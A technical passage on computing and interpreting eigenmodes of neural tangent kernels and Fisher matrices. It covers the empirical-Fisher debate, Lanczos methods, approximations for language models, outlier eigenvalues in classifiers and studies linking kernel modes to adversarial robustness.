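The top mode in the network of Takeuchi and colleagues was the length of the input. For normally distributed inputs with 100 coordinates, that length varies by only about 7%, so the mode is close to constant, yet its eigenvalue is about 64 times those of the individual coordinates. Centring deals with this by subtracting the average gradient from each input's gradient before taking inner products, which removes any direction common to all inputs. In the kernel that Zhang and colleagues derive for classifiers, this subtraction is part of the definition, because the model's probabilities must sum to one and the gradient of the normalising constant is an average gradient. They approximate the average over the model's own distribution by averaging over the dataset.

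Centring a kernel removes what the inputs share, so it is harmless only if that shared part is unimportant. In the example, the targets 3 and 4 consist mostly of their common mean. Centring the trained kernel leaves one mode, (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 5.1. Any two inputs would give this mode, whatever their targets. A centred kernel also no longer matches the flow equation or kernel regression, so it is better for examining modes than for predicting outputs.

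Normalising divides each entry by the lengths of the two gradients, which turns the kernel into a cosine similarity and prevents a few inputs with very large gradients from dominating the top modes. Gordo and colleagues scaled the activations and the back-propagated signals to unit length separately, which has the same effect for a single layer. In the example, the similarity between the two inputs goes from −0.32 before training to +0.32 after, which still shows that the network learned to move the two outputs together. But the top mode becomes (1, 1)/√2, so the 3:4 proportion between the targets is lost.

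### The true and the "empirical" Fisher

All of the Fisher matrices so far average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Much published code uses the labels in the dataset instead, because training has already computed those gradients. With yₙ for the label of input xₙ, the two matrices are

F = Σₙ E[∇log p(y | xₙ) ∇log p(y | xₙ)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model, and

F̃ = Σₙ ∇log p(yₙ | xₙ) ∇log p(yₙ | xₙ)ᵀ.

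In machine learning, F̃ is called the empirical Fisher. Statisticians, including Karakida and colleagues, use that name for F computed on a finite set of inputs, so a reader has to check which matrix the name refers to in a given paper. F̃ is a sum of outer products of loss gradients and shares its eigenvalues with the loss kernel, so choosing F̃ is the same as choosing to differentiate the loss.

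*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) objected to using F̃ in place of F, and Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) set out the case in detail in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. They stress that F̃ is not a sampling estimate of F, because the labels do not come from the model. For squared error, F̃ is the sum of rₙ²∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ, which goes to zero as the network fits its data, while F approaches the Hessian. In the three-parameter network, F has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 0 after training, and F̃ is the zero matrix.

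Defenders of the empirical Fisher usually reply that it agrees with the Fisher at a minimum if the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues accept this only if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. Large networks can be flexible enough, but they then fit the training set almost perfectly and the individual gradients vanish. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good match either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher matched the Fisher poorly for models with at least 85% accuracy and well for a model with 73%, because only the latter made the right assumptions about the data. Far from a minimum, on a small housing-price regression, steps based on the two matrices pointed in almost opposite directions. They also worried about uses outside optimisation, where the empirical Fisher serves to describe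 a network and a bad approximation leads to wrong conclusions.

Practical results are more mixed. *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) reports no difference in convergence or final accuracy between the empirical Fisher and a version with sampled labels when training image networks on ImageNet. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the options in elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old skills by penalising changes to parameters with large diagonal Fisher entries. On a sequence of image tasks built from CIFAR-10, the exact Fisher gave 84.9% accuracy, sampled labels 83.8% and the empirical Fisher 83.3%, compared with 69.5% without protection. Computing the exact Fisher on only 500 examples still gave 84.6%. On an easier sequence built from MNIST, every version computed on the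 full dataset did about equally well, but the best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude for one common implementation, which squares the summed gradient of a whole batch.

The most constructive reply is *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024), by Wu, Yu and colleagues. They traced much of the damage to the fact that a step based on F̃ lowers the loss on every example by about the same amount, even on examples the network has already fitted, which biases the step towards those examples. They proposed dividing each example's term in F̃ by the squared length of its loss gradient at the logits. For squared error that length is |rₙ|, and the division recovers the true Fisher exactly as long as no error is zero. Across 15 training setups, the corrected matrix approximated true Fisher steps better than the empirical Fisher or the sampled-label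 estimate for most of training, and the empirical Fisher was usually worse than plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-100 with almost no damping, test accuracy was 31.0% with the empirical Fisher, 92.8% with sampled labels and 94.3% with the correction.

These experiments give limited evidence about eigenmodes. An optimiser can compensate for a badly scaled matrix by changing its step size or damping, and elastic weight consolidation can do so by changing the penalty strength. No similar adjustment corrects the eigenmodes, because the labels reweight each input separately. At the start of training, the empirical Fisher of the three-parameter network corresponds to a kernel with top mode (−0.49, 0.87), whereas the eNTK has top mode (0.8, −0.6). They differ because the second input is further from its target and so gets more weight in the empirical Fisher.

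Kunstner and colleagues point out that one sampled label per input gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation as F̃. This is the obvious choice for parameter directions, but modes over inputs need an extra step, because the sampled score for input i is εᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where εᵢ is random noise that is as often negative as positive. The matching kernel has entries εᵢεⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a mode that should be (0.6, 0.8) can come out as (0.6, −0.8), depending on the draw. With few classes, one can avoid the problem by using Q exactly. With many, one can take the leading parameter directions from the sampled Fisher matrix and multiply them by the Jacobian of the logits, which contains no sampled labels.

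## Computing the kernel and its leading modes

The direct way to find the eigenvalues of K = JJᵀ is to compute every gradient, store the Jacobian, multiply it by its transpose and pass the result to a standard eigenvalue routine. This works only for very small networks. In Lin's example of a small language model with 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 outputs, the Jacobian has 1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100 = 10¹³ entries. At four bytes each, they take up 40,000 GB, more than a hundred times the memory of a large GPU.

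The kernel K is far smaller than J. In the same example, the flattened kernel has 100,000 rows and takes 40 GB, and the kernel for a single output has 1,000 rows and takes 4 MB. The number of parameters affects the size of J but not of K, because the product sums over the parameters. The methods below all avoid holding J in memory, and some also avoid holding K.

### Exact kernels

The simplest way to save memory is to compute K one layer at a time, since K is a sum of layerwise kernels. A program can compute one layer's gradients, add that layer's contribution to K and discard the gradients. In *TorchNTK*'s benchmark on an eight-layer network of width 1,000 with 1,000 inputs, the program that kept all the gradients ran out of GPU memory, while the layer-by-layer version needed 12 GB. For a small network with 30,000 inputs, though, working by layers doubled memory use, because each layer's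 N × N matrix was larger than its gradients.

The product form of each layerwise kernel saves further memory. The gradient for a weight matrix with W inputs and W outputs has W² entries, but the activations and the sensitivities have only W each. Code that uses the product form needed 0.28 GB in the same benchmark.

Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, generalised the idea to almost any architecture. Their method, structured derivatives, records which small part of each operation's Jacobian determines the rest, and multiplies only those parts. They compared it with multiplying the full Jacobians and with NTK-vector products, which build the kernel column by column from forward and backward passes. The table below gives the leading terms of each method's complexity for a fully connected network with L layers of width W and C outputs. The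 last column uses N = 1,000, C = 100, L = 10 and W = 1,000.

| Method | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying full Jacobians | N²C²LW² | 10¹⁷ |
| NTK-vector products | N²CLW² | 10¹⁵ |
| Structured derivatives | NCLW² + N²C²LW | 10¹⁴ |

NTK-vector products have the advantage when there are more outputs than units per layer, or only one input. Structured derivatives were almost always faster in practice, and they could handle networks up to eight times as wide, with 64 times as many parameters. For image classifiers with 1,000 classes, they were often the only way to compute the full 1,000 × 1,000 block for a pair of images. The saving is smaller for convolutional networks because they reuse each weight at many positions, so a forward pass takes more computation relative to the number of parameters.

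These methods reorder the computation without changing the result, apart from rounding. They are the best choice for a per-class kernel on a few thousand inputs. However, they still have to store K, and even for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and only ten classes, the flattened kernel takes 1.8 terabytes in double precision.

### Leading modes without the kernel matrix

An analyst who wants only the largest modes doesn't need K either. Some eigenvalue algorithms use a matrix only by multiplying vectors by it, and

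Kv = J(Jᵀv)

takes two passes through the data. Jᵀv is the gradient of the single number v₁f(x₁) + … + v_N f(x_N) with respect to the parameters, so ordinary backpropagation computes it. The result g has one entry per parameter. Jg is the rate at which the outputs change when the parameters move in the direction g, and forward-mode differentiation computes that at a cost comparable to running the network. In Lin's example, g takes 0.4 GB and v takes 0.4 MB, in place of 40,000 GB.

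The usual algorithm is Lanczos iteration. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by K repeatedly, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the basis of these vectors, K becomes a small matrix T with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and immediately beside it. The largest eigenvalues of T quickly approach those of K. Lin uses 2k steps to find the k leading modes. In pseudocode:

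```
multiply(v):                                # returns K v
    g = 0                                   # one entry per parameter
    for each minibatch B:
        g = g + gradient of [sum over i in B of v_i · f(x_i; w)]
    for each minibatch B:
        r_B = d/dt f(x_B; w + t g) at t = 0
    return r

q_1 = random unit vector;  q_0 = 0;  β_0 = 0;  m = 2k
for i = 1 to m:
    r = multiply(q_i) − β_(i−1) q_(i−1)
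    α_i = q_i · r
    r = r − α_i q_i
    for j = 1 to i:  r = r − (q_j · r) q_j  # removes rounding errors
    β_i = length of r
    if β_i is close to 0:  m = i;  stop
    q_(i+1) = r / β_i

T = matrix with α_1…α_m on the diagonal, β_1…β_(m−1) beside it
(θ_j, s_j) = eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of T, largest first
for j = 1 to k:
    mode_j = s_j[1] q_1 + … + s_j[m] q_m    # eigenvalue θ_j
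    residual_j = β_m · |s_j[m]|
```

Most variants of the kernel need only a small change to `multiply`. For a layerwise kernel, the gradient covers only that layer's parameters. For a diagonal Fisher kernel, `multiply` divides g by the diagonal of F between the two loops. For a centred kernel, it subtracts the mean of v from v at the start and the mean of r from r at the end.

The residual is the length of Kv − θv for the computed mode, and finding it takes almost no extra computation. Some true eigenvalue always lies within that distance of θ, but it need not be the largest. The trained three-parameter network above has K = [[6.8, 2.4], [2.4, 8.2]], with eigenvalues 10 and 5. If Lanczos starts at (1, 0), one step gives θ = 6.8 with a residual of 2.4, and the eigenvalue within that distance is 5, not 10. The second step gives both eigenvalues exactly. The residual divided by the gap to the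 next eigenvalue roughly bounds how far the computed vector can have turned towards other modes.

In exact arithmetic, Lanczos started from a single vector finds only one mode for each distinct eigenvalue. In very wide untrained networks, the per-class kernels coincide, so every eigenvalue of the flattened kernel occurs C times and a single run would miss most of the leading modes. Starting from a block of several vectors avoids this.

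Zhang and colleagues used the same products for their low-rank Neural Fisher Kernel, but with power iteration, which is simpler but slower because it repeatedly multiplies and rescales a vector without building T. On the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, one multiplication shrinks the second mode about 42-fold relative to the first. But after the first mode is removed, the ratio of the next two eigenvalues is only 1.4, so shrinking the third mode a thousandfold relative to the second takes about 21 multiplications.

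To measure the error, Zhang and colleagues computed the full kernel of a small convolutional network on MNIST and compared the 128 largest eigenvalues. The relative error was below 10⁻⁷ for the leading ones. The error in the eigenvectors is roughly the square root of the error in the eigenvalues, so the modes are somewhat less accurate than this figure suggests. The running time grew almost linearly with the number of inputs, whereas the method that formed the whole kernel failed beyond 16,384 inputs.

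The method also keeps the parameter direction for each mode, so scoring a new input takes a single forward-mode pass. A linear classifier on 128 of these scores reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10, as good as one using all 5.9 million gradient entries. The low-rank kernel therefore preserves the leading modes and, at least in this test, the information a classifier needs. It discards the small eigenvalues, which matter when kernel regression inverts the matrix.

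Lanczos can also run on the parameter side, using products of the form Jᵀ(Ju), as *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) does. Each basis vector has one entry per parameter, so storing 50 of them for a model with 100 million parameters takes 20 GB. The input side usually needs less memory unless the dataset is very large.

### Working at the last hidden layer of a language model

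A language model has one output for every token, or word piece, in its vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M, the small Google model that Lin analysed, has a vocabulary of 262,144, so on 1,024 inputs its flattened kernel has 268,435,456 rows. One vector of that length takes about 1 GB, and Lanczos has to store dozens of them.

The logits, however, are a fixed linear function of the model's last hidden activations, which in this model have only 640 entries. Let U be the unembedding matrix, and let K_r be the kernel that results from treating the 640 activations as the outputs. Then

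K_out = (I ⊗ U) K_r (I ⊗ Uᵀ),

where I ⊗ U means applying U to each input separately. K_out cannot have more non-zero eigenvalues than K_r has rows. Let S = I ⊗ UᵀU, which applies a 640 × 640 matrix to each input. The smaller matrix

K̃ = S^½ K_r S^½

has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K_out, by the same argument that links JJᵀ and JᵀJ. If q is an eigenvector of K̃, the matching eigenvector of K_out is (I ⊗ U) S^(−½) q. The matrix now has 1,024 × 640 = 655,360 rows. Storing it would still take 1.7 TB, so Lanczos remains necessary, but each vector takes only 2.6 MB.

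This step is exact if the activations are the ones that U directly multiplies, after any final normalisation, and if the kernel leaves out the parameters of U. Including them would add the unembedding's own layerwise kernel. Lin met these conditions by using only the output matrix of one MLP at a time, and computed 25 modes for each of the 18 layers. Some of these modes tracked grammatical categories. For the softmax-weighted kernel, the same step works with UᵀQᵢU in place of UᵀU, where Qᵢ is the weighting for input i.

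Restricting the parameters in this way also makes the computation manageable for larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) computed the Fisher spectrum of each of the 144 attention heads and MLPs in the language model Pythia-1B at 154 points in training, more than 22,000 spectra.

### Projecting the gradients

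If an analyst needs the whole kernel and the exact methods are too slow, random projection shortens each gradient before the products. One multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with d columns and keeps the d resulting numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, in the form that Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, use, guarantees that some projection preserves all squared distances between N gradients to within a fraction ε if

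d > 8 ln N / ε².

For 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, d is about 5,500, regardless of how many parameters the network has. Storing the random matrix for a network with 100 million parameters would take 2,200 GB, so practical code has to generate it piece by piece or use a sparse one.

The guarantee concerns distances, and the error it allows in a kernel entry is proportional to the squared lengths of the two gradients. Large entries are therefore well preserved, but an entry close to zero can end up with the wrong sign. A Gaussian projection to d = 10,240 dimensions also mixes two modes of similar size by about 1/√d, or 1%, of their eigenvalue. A leading mode well separated from the others stays almost the same, but modes whose eigenvalues differ by less than about 1% are blended together.

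*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) used cosine similarities to compare projected and exact kernels on ResNet18, an image network, and BERT-base, a language model. The number of pairs with a given error fell roughly exponentially as the error grew, though the reference curve was fitted by eye. Typical errors were therefore much smaller than the worst case that the lemma covers.

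Mahowald and colleagues combined projection with a much smaller, synthetic dataset, and then compressed the gradients. For ResNet-18 on a ten-class image dataset, this cut time and storage by a factor of up to about 10⁵. Between 31 and 41 modes held 95% of each class kernel's total, and kernel regression on only five synthetic gradients was 76% accurate. The method preserves regression accuracy, but its modes assign scores to synthetic examples, so an analyst has to map them back to find which real inputs a mode responds to.

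Some estimates of the kernel K take little compute and are correct on average, but a single estimate is not enough to find K's modes. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates K for networks trained on physical equations by drawing a random vector g and symmetrising (Kg)gᵀ. The average of these estimates is K, apart from a small discretisation error. But each one has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, whatever K is, so finding the modes requires averaging a great many of them.

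### Replacing many outputs with one

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, shrink the flattened kernel by replacing the C logits with one number, either a single logit or the sum of all logits divided by √C. They use the resulting N × N kernel for every class and set the entries between classes to zero. For CIFAR-10, this reduces memory use from 1.8 TB to 18 GB.

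They proved that for a fully connected network of width n with random weights, the relative error in the kernel is of order 1/√n, so quadrupling the width halves it. The same rate holds for the largest eigenvalue and for the predictions of kernel regression. These proofs do not cover trained networks. When they trained four architectures on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the approximate and exact kernels increasingly differed in overall size, largest eigenvalue and condition number, but the regression predictions from the two became nearly identical within 50 epochs, which they could not explain. Regression was usually slightly more accurate with the approximate kernel than with the exact one. After training, the approximation therefore preserves the regression predictions but is not reliable for the modes.

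Summing the logits can hide what a classifier has learned. If a two-class network computes the logits g(x) and −g(x), their sum is always zero, and so is the kernel. More generally, the sum measures the common shift in the logits, which does not affect the predicted probabilities. Under cross-entropy, the errors in an input's logits add up to zero, so gradient descent without weight decay never changes the sum of the unembedding's rows. This sum of rows keeps its random initial value, and the summed kernel uses it to weight what the network has learned in the layers below. Mohamadi and colleagues suspected that the sum of logits would be the more sensible choice after training, but a single logit is safer for reading modes because it gives the exact kernel for its class.

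### Kronecker-factored Fisher matrices

A Fisher kernel also needs the inverse of F, which for one layer with a million weights has 10¹² entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces each layer's block of F with two small matrices. The gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the incoming activations a and the back-propagated signal b, so the exact block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ. K-FAC uses the product of the averages instead:

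F_layer ≈ A ⊗ B, with A = E[aaᵀ] and B = E[bbᵀ].

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, A and B together take 8 MB to store, while the full Fisher matrix takes 4 TB. The inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so the layer's Fisher kernel becomes (aᵀA⁻¹a′)(bᵀB⁻¹b′), the product of two similarities that are easy to compute.

The K-FAC approximation is exact if activations and backpropagated signals are statistically independent. In a trained network they usually are not, because which units fire affects the errors that flow back. Suppose two equally frequent inputs have activations that are perpendicular unit vectors, and signals that are too. The exact block of F then has two non-zero eigenvalues, both ½. K-FAC gives four eigenvalues of ¼, and two of the four directions pair one input's activations with the other's signal, which never occur together. K-FAC therefore gets the sum of the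 eigenvalues right in this example but the modes wrong. It is a reasonable way to rescale gradients, but only a rough guide to the leading directions of F.

The Kronecker structure can also be exact for part of a kernel. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) split the kernel for all of a network's internal activations into a part for the immediate effect of the weights and a part for how changes propagate onwards. The weights' part is exactly the Kronecker product of a matrix of activation similarities and an identity matrix, which they confirmed on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. But propagation can strongly reshape the spectrum, so the activations alone do not determine the leading modes.

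### Catching a bad result

The most useful check is to compute the exact kernel on a hundred or so of the inputs and compare it with the approximation, entry by entry and mode by mode. For matrix-free code, uᵀ(Kv) and vᵀ(Ku) must agree for random u and v, and Jg must match the change in the outputs after a small step along g. Batch normalisation should be in evaluation mode, because otherwise the output for one input depends on the others in its minibatch and the kernel changes with the batch size.

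A second Lanczos run with a new random starting vector shows whether the modes are stable. If two vectors change between runs but span the same plane, the algorithm has worked and the eigenvalues are too close to separate the modes. If the plane changes too, more Lanczos steps usually help. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), which applies Lanczos to second derivatives of the loss, found that one random start was enough to recover the spectrum and that the number of steps was the main limit. The spectrum also barely changed between 10 million and 100 million tokens of text. It is worth testing sample size for the kernel too, since modes computed from 1,000 inputs may change with a new sample.

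Comparing the leading eigenvalues with the sum of all eigenvalues shows how much of the kernel the leading modes leave out. Averaging zᵀKz = ‖Jᵀz‖² over vectors z of random signs estimates this sum, with one backward pass per vector. *Spectral Reach* (2026) uses this estimator for the lengths of individual gradients.

The smallest eigenvalues are the least reliable. Single-precision numbers carry about seven digits, so an eigenvalue below about 10⁻⁷ of the largest is probably rounding noise. In one of Mohamadi and colleagues' convolutional networks, the exact kernel's smallest eigenvalue was close to zero and the approximate kernel's was above 0.001, so their condition numbers were very different. Kernel regression divides by these eigenvalues, so its results can be wrong even when the leading modes are accurate.

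### Software

The general-purpose frameworks JAX and PyTorch are enough for computing leading modes, since both provide the forward and backward products in the pseudocode. The most recent dedicated tool is gentk, which Hazelden and colleagues released with their 2026 paper and which does matrix-free products and randomised trace estimates. Novak and colleagues put their exact methods into Neural Tangents, a JAX library that can automatically pick the method that needs the least computation for a given network. TorchNTK offers layerwise kernels in PyTorch. Neural Tangents dates from 2020 and TorchNTK from 2022, so an analyst should test either on a small network with current versions of JAX or PyTorch before relying on it.

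## Reading the eigenvalues and eigenmodes

The result of the computation is a short list of eigenvalues and, for each of them, a mode: a list of N scores, one per input. The eigenvalue has an exact meaning. Suppose v is a unit-length mode of K = JJᵀ with eigenvalue λ, and the parameters move a small distance ε in the matching direction, Jᵀv/√λ. The outputs then change by

J(εJᵀv/√λ) = ε√λ v.

Each mode is a pattern of output changes across the inputs, and √λ is the size of that pattern per unit of parameter movement. Among parameter steps of a given length, a step in the direction that corresponds to the top mode changes the outputs most. In the trained three-parameter network, the top mode is (0.6, 0.8) with eigenvalue 10, so a step of length 0.01 in its direction raises the two outputs by about 0.019 and 0.025. The other mode is (0.8, −0.6) with eigenvalue 5, and a step of the same length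 in its direction raises one output by about 0.018 and lowers the other by about 0.013.

A large eigenvalue means that small parameter changes can easily alter the outputs along its eigenvector v. The products vᵀf and vᵀy measure how strongly that pattern appears in the network's current outputs f and in the labels y, which the eigenvalue alone does not show. Computing them requires no further gradients.

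### Scoring new inputs

A mode gives scores only to the N inputs in the kernel matrix, but a weighted sum of similarities extends it to any other input x:

s(x) = (1/λ) [v₁K(x, x₁) + … + v_N K(x, x_N)].

On the original inputs this gives the mode itself, because Kv = λv. For a new input such as (1, 1), the similarities to the two original inputs of the three-parameter network are 9.2 and 10.6. Its score on the top mode is (0.6 × 9.2 + 0.8 × 10.6)/10 = 1.4, and its score on the other mode is 0.2.

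Lin leaves out the factor 1/λ, which changes only the scale of the scores. Including the factor divides any error in the similarities by λ, so an error of 0.01 in their sum shifts the score by 0.001 if λ is 10, but by 10 if λ is 0.001. The extension is therefore reliable only for the leading modes.

The sign of a mode is arbitrary, because if v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the software may return either. An input's score can't be interpreted as high or low until the analyst fixes the sign, so it helps to inspect the inputs with the most positive and the most negative scores. To compare a mode with a known feature, Lin picked the sign on one half of the data and measured the match on the other half, which avoids counting a lucky choice of sign as evidence.

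Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, remove the ambiguity by multiplying each score by the labels' component along the mode:

fⱼ(x) = (vⱼᵀy) sⱼ(x).

Here vⱼ appears twice, so its sign cancels. The sum of these functions over all modes is the kernel regression prediction, and each function is a small classifier that one can test separately. However, a mode unrelated to the labels gets a function close to zero, even if it corresponds to something the network detects.

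### How many modes to read

Eigenvalues plotted in order of size on a logarithmic scale often show sharp drops. These gaps are natural cutoffs for selecting modes, and Lin used two of them to choose blocks of modes in a small network trained on modular addition. Trained classifiers often have a few isolated eigenvalues, called outliers, above a bulk of eigenvalues so closely spaced that their histogram looks continuous.

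Without a clear gap, any cut-off is arbitrary. The effective dimension replaces it with a soft count:

d(α) = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + α).

A mode counts almost fully if its eigenvalue is far above α, by half if it equals α, and hardly at all if it is far below. The formula comes from kernel regression with a ridge, a constant α added to the diagonal of K to keep the regression from fitting noise. The factor λ/(λ + α) is the share of the labels' component along a mode that this regression reproduces on its training inputs. The damped Fisher kernel contains the same factor, with α = Nδ. For a kernel with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the counts are:

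| α | λ = 100 | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 1.51 |

The answer depends on α, so a curve over a range of α is more informative than one number. Other measures avoid α but weight the eigenvalues differently. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) uses the effective rank, exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of eigenvalue j in the total. The effective rank of the kernel in the table is 1.43. Tsilivis and Kempe report the leading modes' share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. In the example, the top mode holds 99% of that sum but only 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Figures for "concentration" from different papers are therefore comparable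 only if the formulas match.

### Modes with nearly equal eigenvalues

The gaps between eigenvalues also determine whether an individual mode can be interpreted reliably. Suppose two modes have eigenvalues 1 and 0.98, and a new sample of inputs adds 0.02 to the kernel's off-diagonal entry between them. The matrix for these two modes becomes [[1, 0.02], [0.02, 0.98]], and its eigenvectors are rotated 32° from the old ones. With eigenvalues 2 and 1, the same change rotates them by about 1°. If two modes have close eigenvalues that are well separated from the rest, the plane they span is stable, but the individual directions within it are not. An interpretation of one such mode may not hold for a different sample or random seed.

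There is a related problem even when the eigenvalues are far apart. The modes of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, whereas features usually overlap. Suppose feature A is present in inputs 1 and 2, feature B is present in inputs 2 and 3, and each feature adds its own unit vector to an input's gradient, perpendicular to the other's. With a = (1, 1, 0) and b = (0, 1, 1), the kernel is

K = aaᵀ + bbᵀ = [[1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 1], [0, 1, 1]].

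The kernel's top mode is proportional to (1, 2, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and the next to (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The entries of the top mode are proportional to the number of features present in each input, and the sign of the second mode's entries shows which feature is present when only one is. Neither mode matches feature A or feature B, although the kernel is built only from those two features.

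Both problems are reasons to compare subspaces instead of single modes. Let the columns of V be k modes, and let the columns of W be m perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the features of interest. The subspace overlap score that Lin uses is the sum of all squared inner products between the two sets:

S = ‖VᵀW‖²_F = Σⱼ Σₗ (vⱼ · wₗ)².

The overlap between the two subspaces, which have dimensions k and m, ranges from 0 when they are perpendicular to the smaller of k and m when one contains the other. Rotating the modes within their subspace does not change it. In the example, feature A has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the top mode and 0.5 with the other. The squares are about 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1, so A lies entirely in the subspace spanned by the two modes.

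A high score needs a baseline, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. For k modes, an m-dimensional family of features and N inputs, the expected score for random subspaces is km/N. With k = 56, m = 28 and N = 841, this gives 1.86, close to the 1.83 and 1.80 that Lin measured for random vectors in the modular-addition network. If k equals N, every feature gets a perfect score. Even when k is small, a perfect score shows only that the features lie somewhere in the subspace, and finding them within it requires further information, such as labels.

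### Outliers in trained classifiers

Early measurements on small classifiers found about as many outlier eigenvalues as classes. Papyan (2020) explained why in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, using networks of realistic size. The Fisher matrix is built from the loss gradients for every training image and every possible label, weighted by the label's predicted probability. Papyan grouped these gradients by the image's true class and the label used to compute the gradient. For C classes, this gives C² group averages, called cross-class means. For each true class, averaging the groups for the incorrect labels gives a class mean, so there are C class means.

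The Fisher matrix is exactly the sum of four parts. They come from the class means, the deviations of the cross-class means from the class means, the spread of images within each group, and the correct-label groups, whose part is close to zero after training. Papyan subtracted one part at a time and checked which eigenvalues disappeared. The main test used VGG11, an image network with 28 million parameters, trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Removing the class means eliminated the ten largest outliers, removing the cross-class part eliminated a smaller cluster of eigenvalues, and removing the within-group spread eliminated the main bulk. Papyan describes a general pattern for C classes, with one very large eigenvalue from the average over all classes, C − 1 further outliers, C(C − 1) smaller eigenvalues and a bulk. For ten classes, the first three counts are 1, 9 and 90.

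If the gradients for a class cluster tightly around their mean, the matching modes of the softmax-weighted kernel give similar scores to all images in that class, apart from differences in the network's confidence. The outlier modes of a classifier should therefore mostly reveal its classes. Finer distinctions, such as a dog's breed when the label is only "dog", would belong to the within-group part, where the eigenvalues are hard to separate.

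Papyan traced this pattern to the activations and back-propagated signals of an eight-layer network with 2,048 units per hidden layer. A class's mean gradient in a layer is approximately its mean activation times its mean back-propagated signal, and in both factors the class outliers become more separated from the bulk in deeper layers. This also explains why the outliers of K-FAC, which pairs one class's activations with another's signals, were badly misaligned with those of the true Fisher matrix. A version that multiplies the two factors class by class and then averages matched the true spectrum much better in the deeper layers.

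Outliers do not prove that a network has learned any internal features, because Papyan derived the same pattern for multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers. The inputs in this model are perpendicular class means of length t plus random noise, and the classifier gives probability 1 − α to the correct class. Papyan's formulas make the expected Fisher matrix's class outliers, smaller outliers and bulk proportional to

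t²(1 − α) + b, t²/C + b and b, with b = 2 − αC/(C − 1).

With ten classes, t = 10 and 90% confidence, the ratios are about 49:6.3:1. Structured inputs and a softmax are enough to produce the outliers.

The absence of outliers is equally weak evidence that the classes do not differ. The spectrum may show no outliers for classes that do differ if the class means are small or if there are more classes than units in a layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch, also pushes outliers towards the bulk, and Papyan attributes this to its subtraction of the overall mean. Papyan recommends measuring class means directly instead of relying on eigenvalues, which is good advice when the analyst knows the groups in advance. Eigenmodes are useful for finding unlabelled groups, for which the analyst has no class means to measure.

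### Robust and fragile patterns in image networks

Two 2022 studies of adversarial examples looked at what the modes of image kernels respond to. Adversarial examples are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. One explanation for these errors is that classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested this with infinite-width kernels, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and aeroplanes and 50,000 MNIST digits. They treated each function fⱼ as a classifier, measuring its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images and its robustness by its accuracy after an attack aimed at that function alone. Among the first 100 modes of a fully connected and a convolutional kernel, the robust ones were mostly at the top of the spectrum. Many others were useful but fragile. To visualise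 a mode, they plotted the gradient of fⱼ with respect to the pixels of an image. The first five modes looked similar across seven architectures. For a picture of a car, the fourth seemed to follow the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The fragile modes looked like noise.

Very wide networks with small learning rates behaved as these kernels predict. Attacks computed from the kernel, without the network's weights, lowered accuracy about as much as attacks on the network itself, eventually to 0%. But keeping only the robust modes did not give a robust classifier with good accuracy, so the division into robust and fragile modes did not lead directly to a defence.

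Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, later proved that the robust NTK features are the ones a network learns early. They also built a defence from the last hidden layer's activations. It ranks each eigenvector u of the activations' second-moment matrix, for each class, by

λ(β · u)²,

where β is the class's weight vector in the output layer, and discards the low-ranked directions. On several image datasets this improved robustness at no extra cost when the network runs. The formula is a useful correction to ranking by eigenvalue alone, since a direction with a large λ has no effect on a class whose weights are perpendicular to it.

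Tsilivis and Kempe's pictures come from infinite-width kernels, so an edge or colour pattern among the top modes reflects the photographs and the architecture, not anything a network learned.

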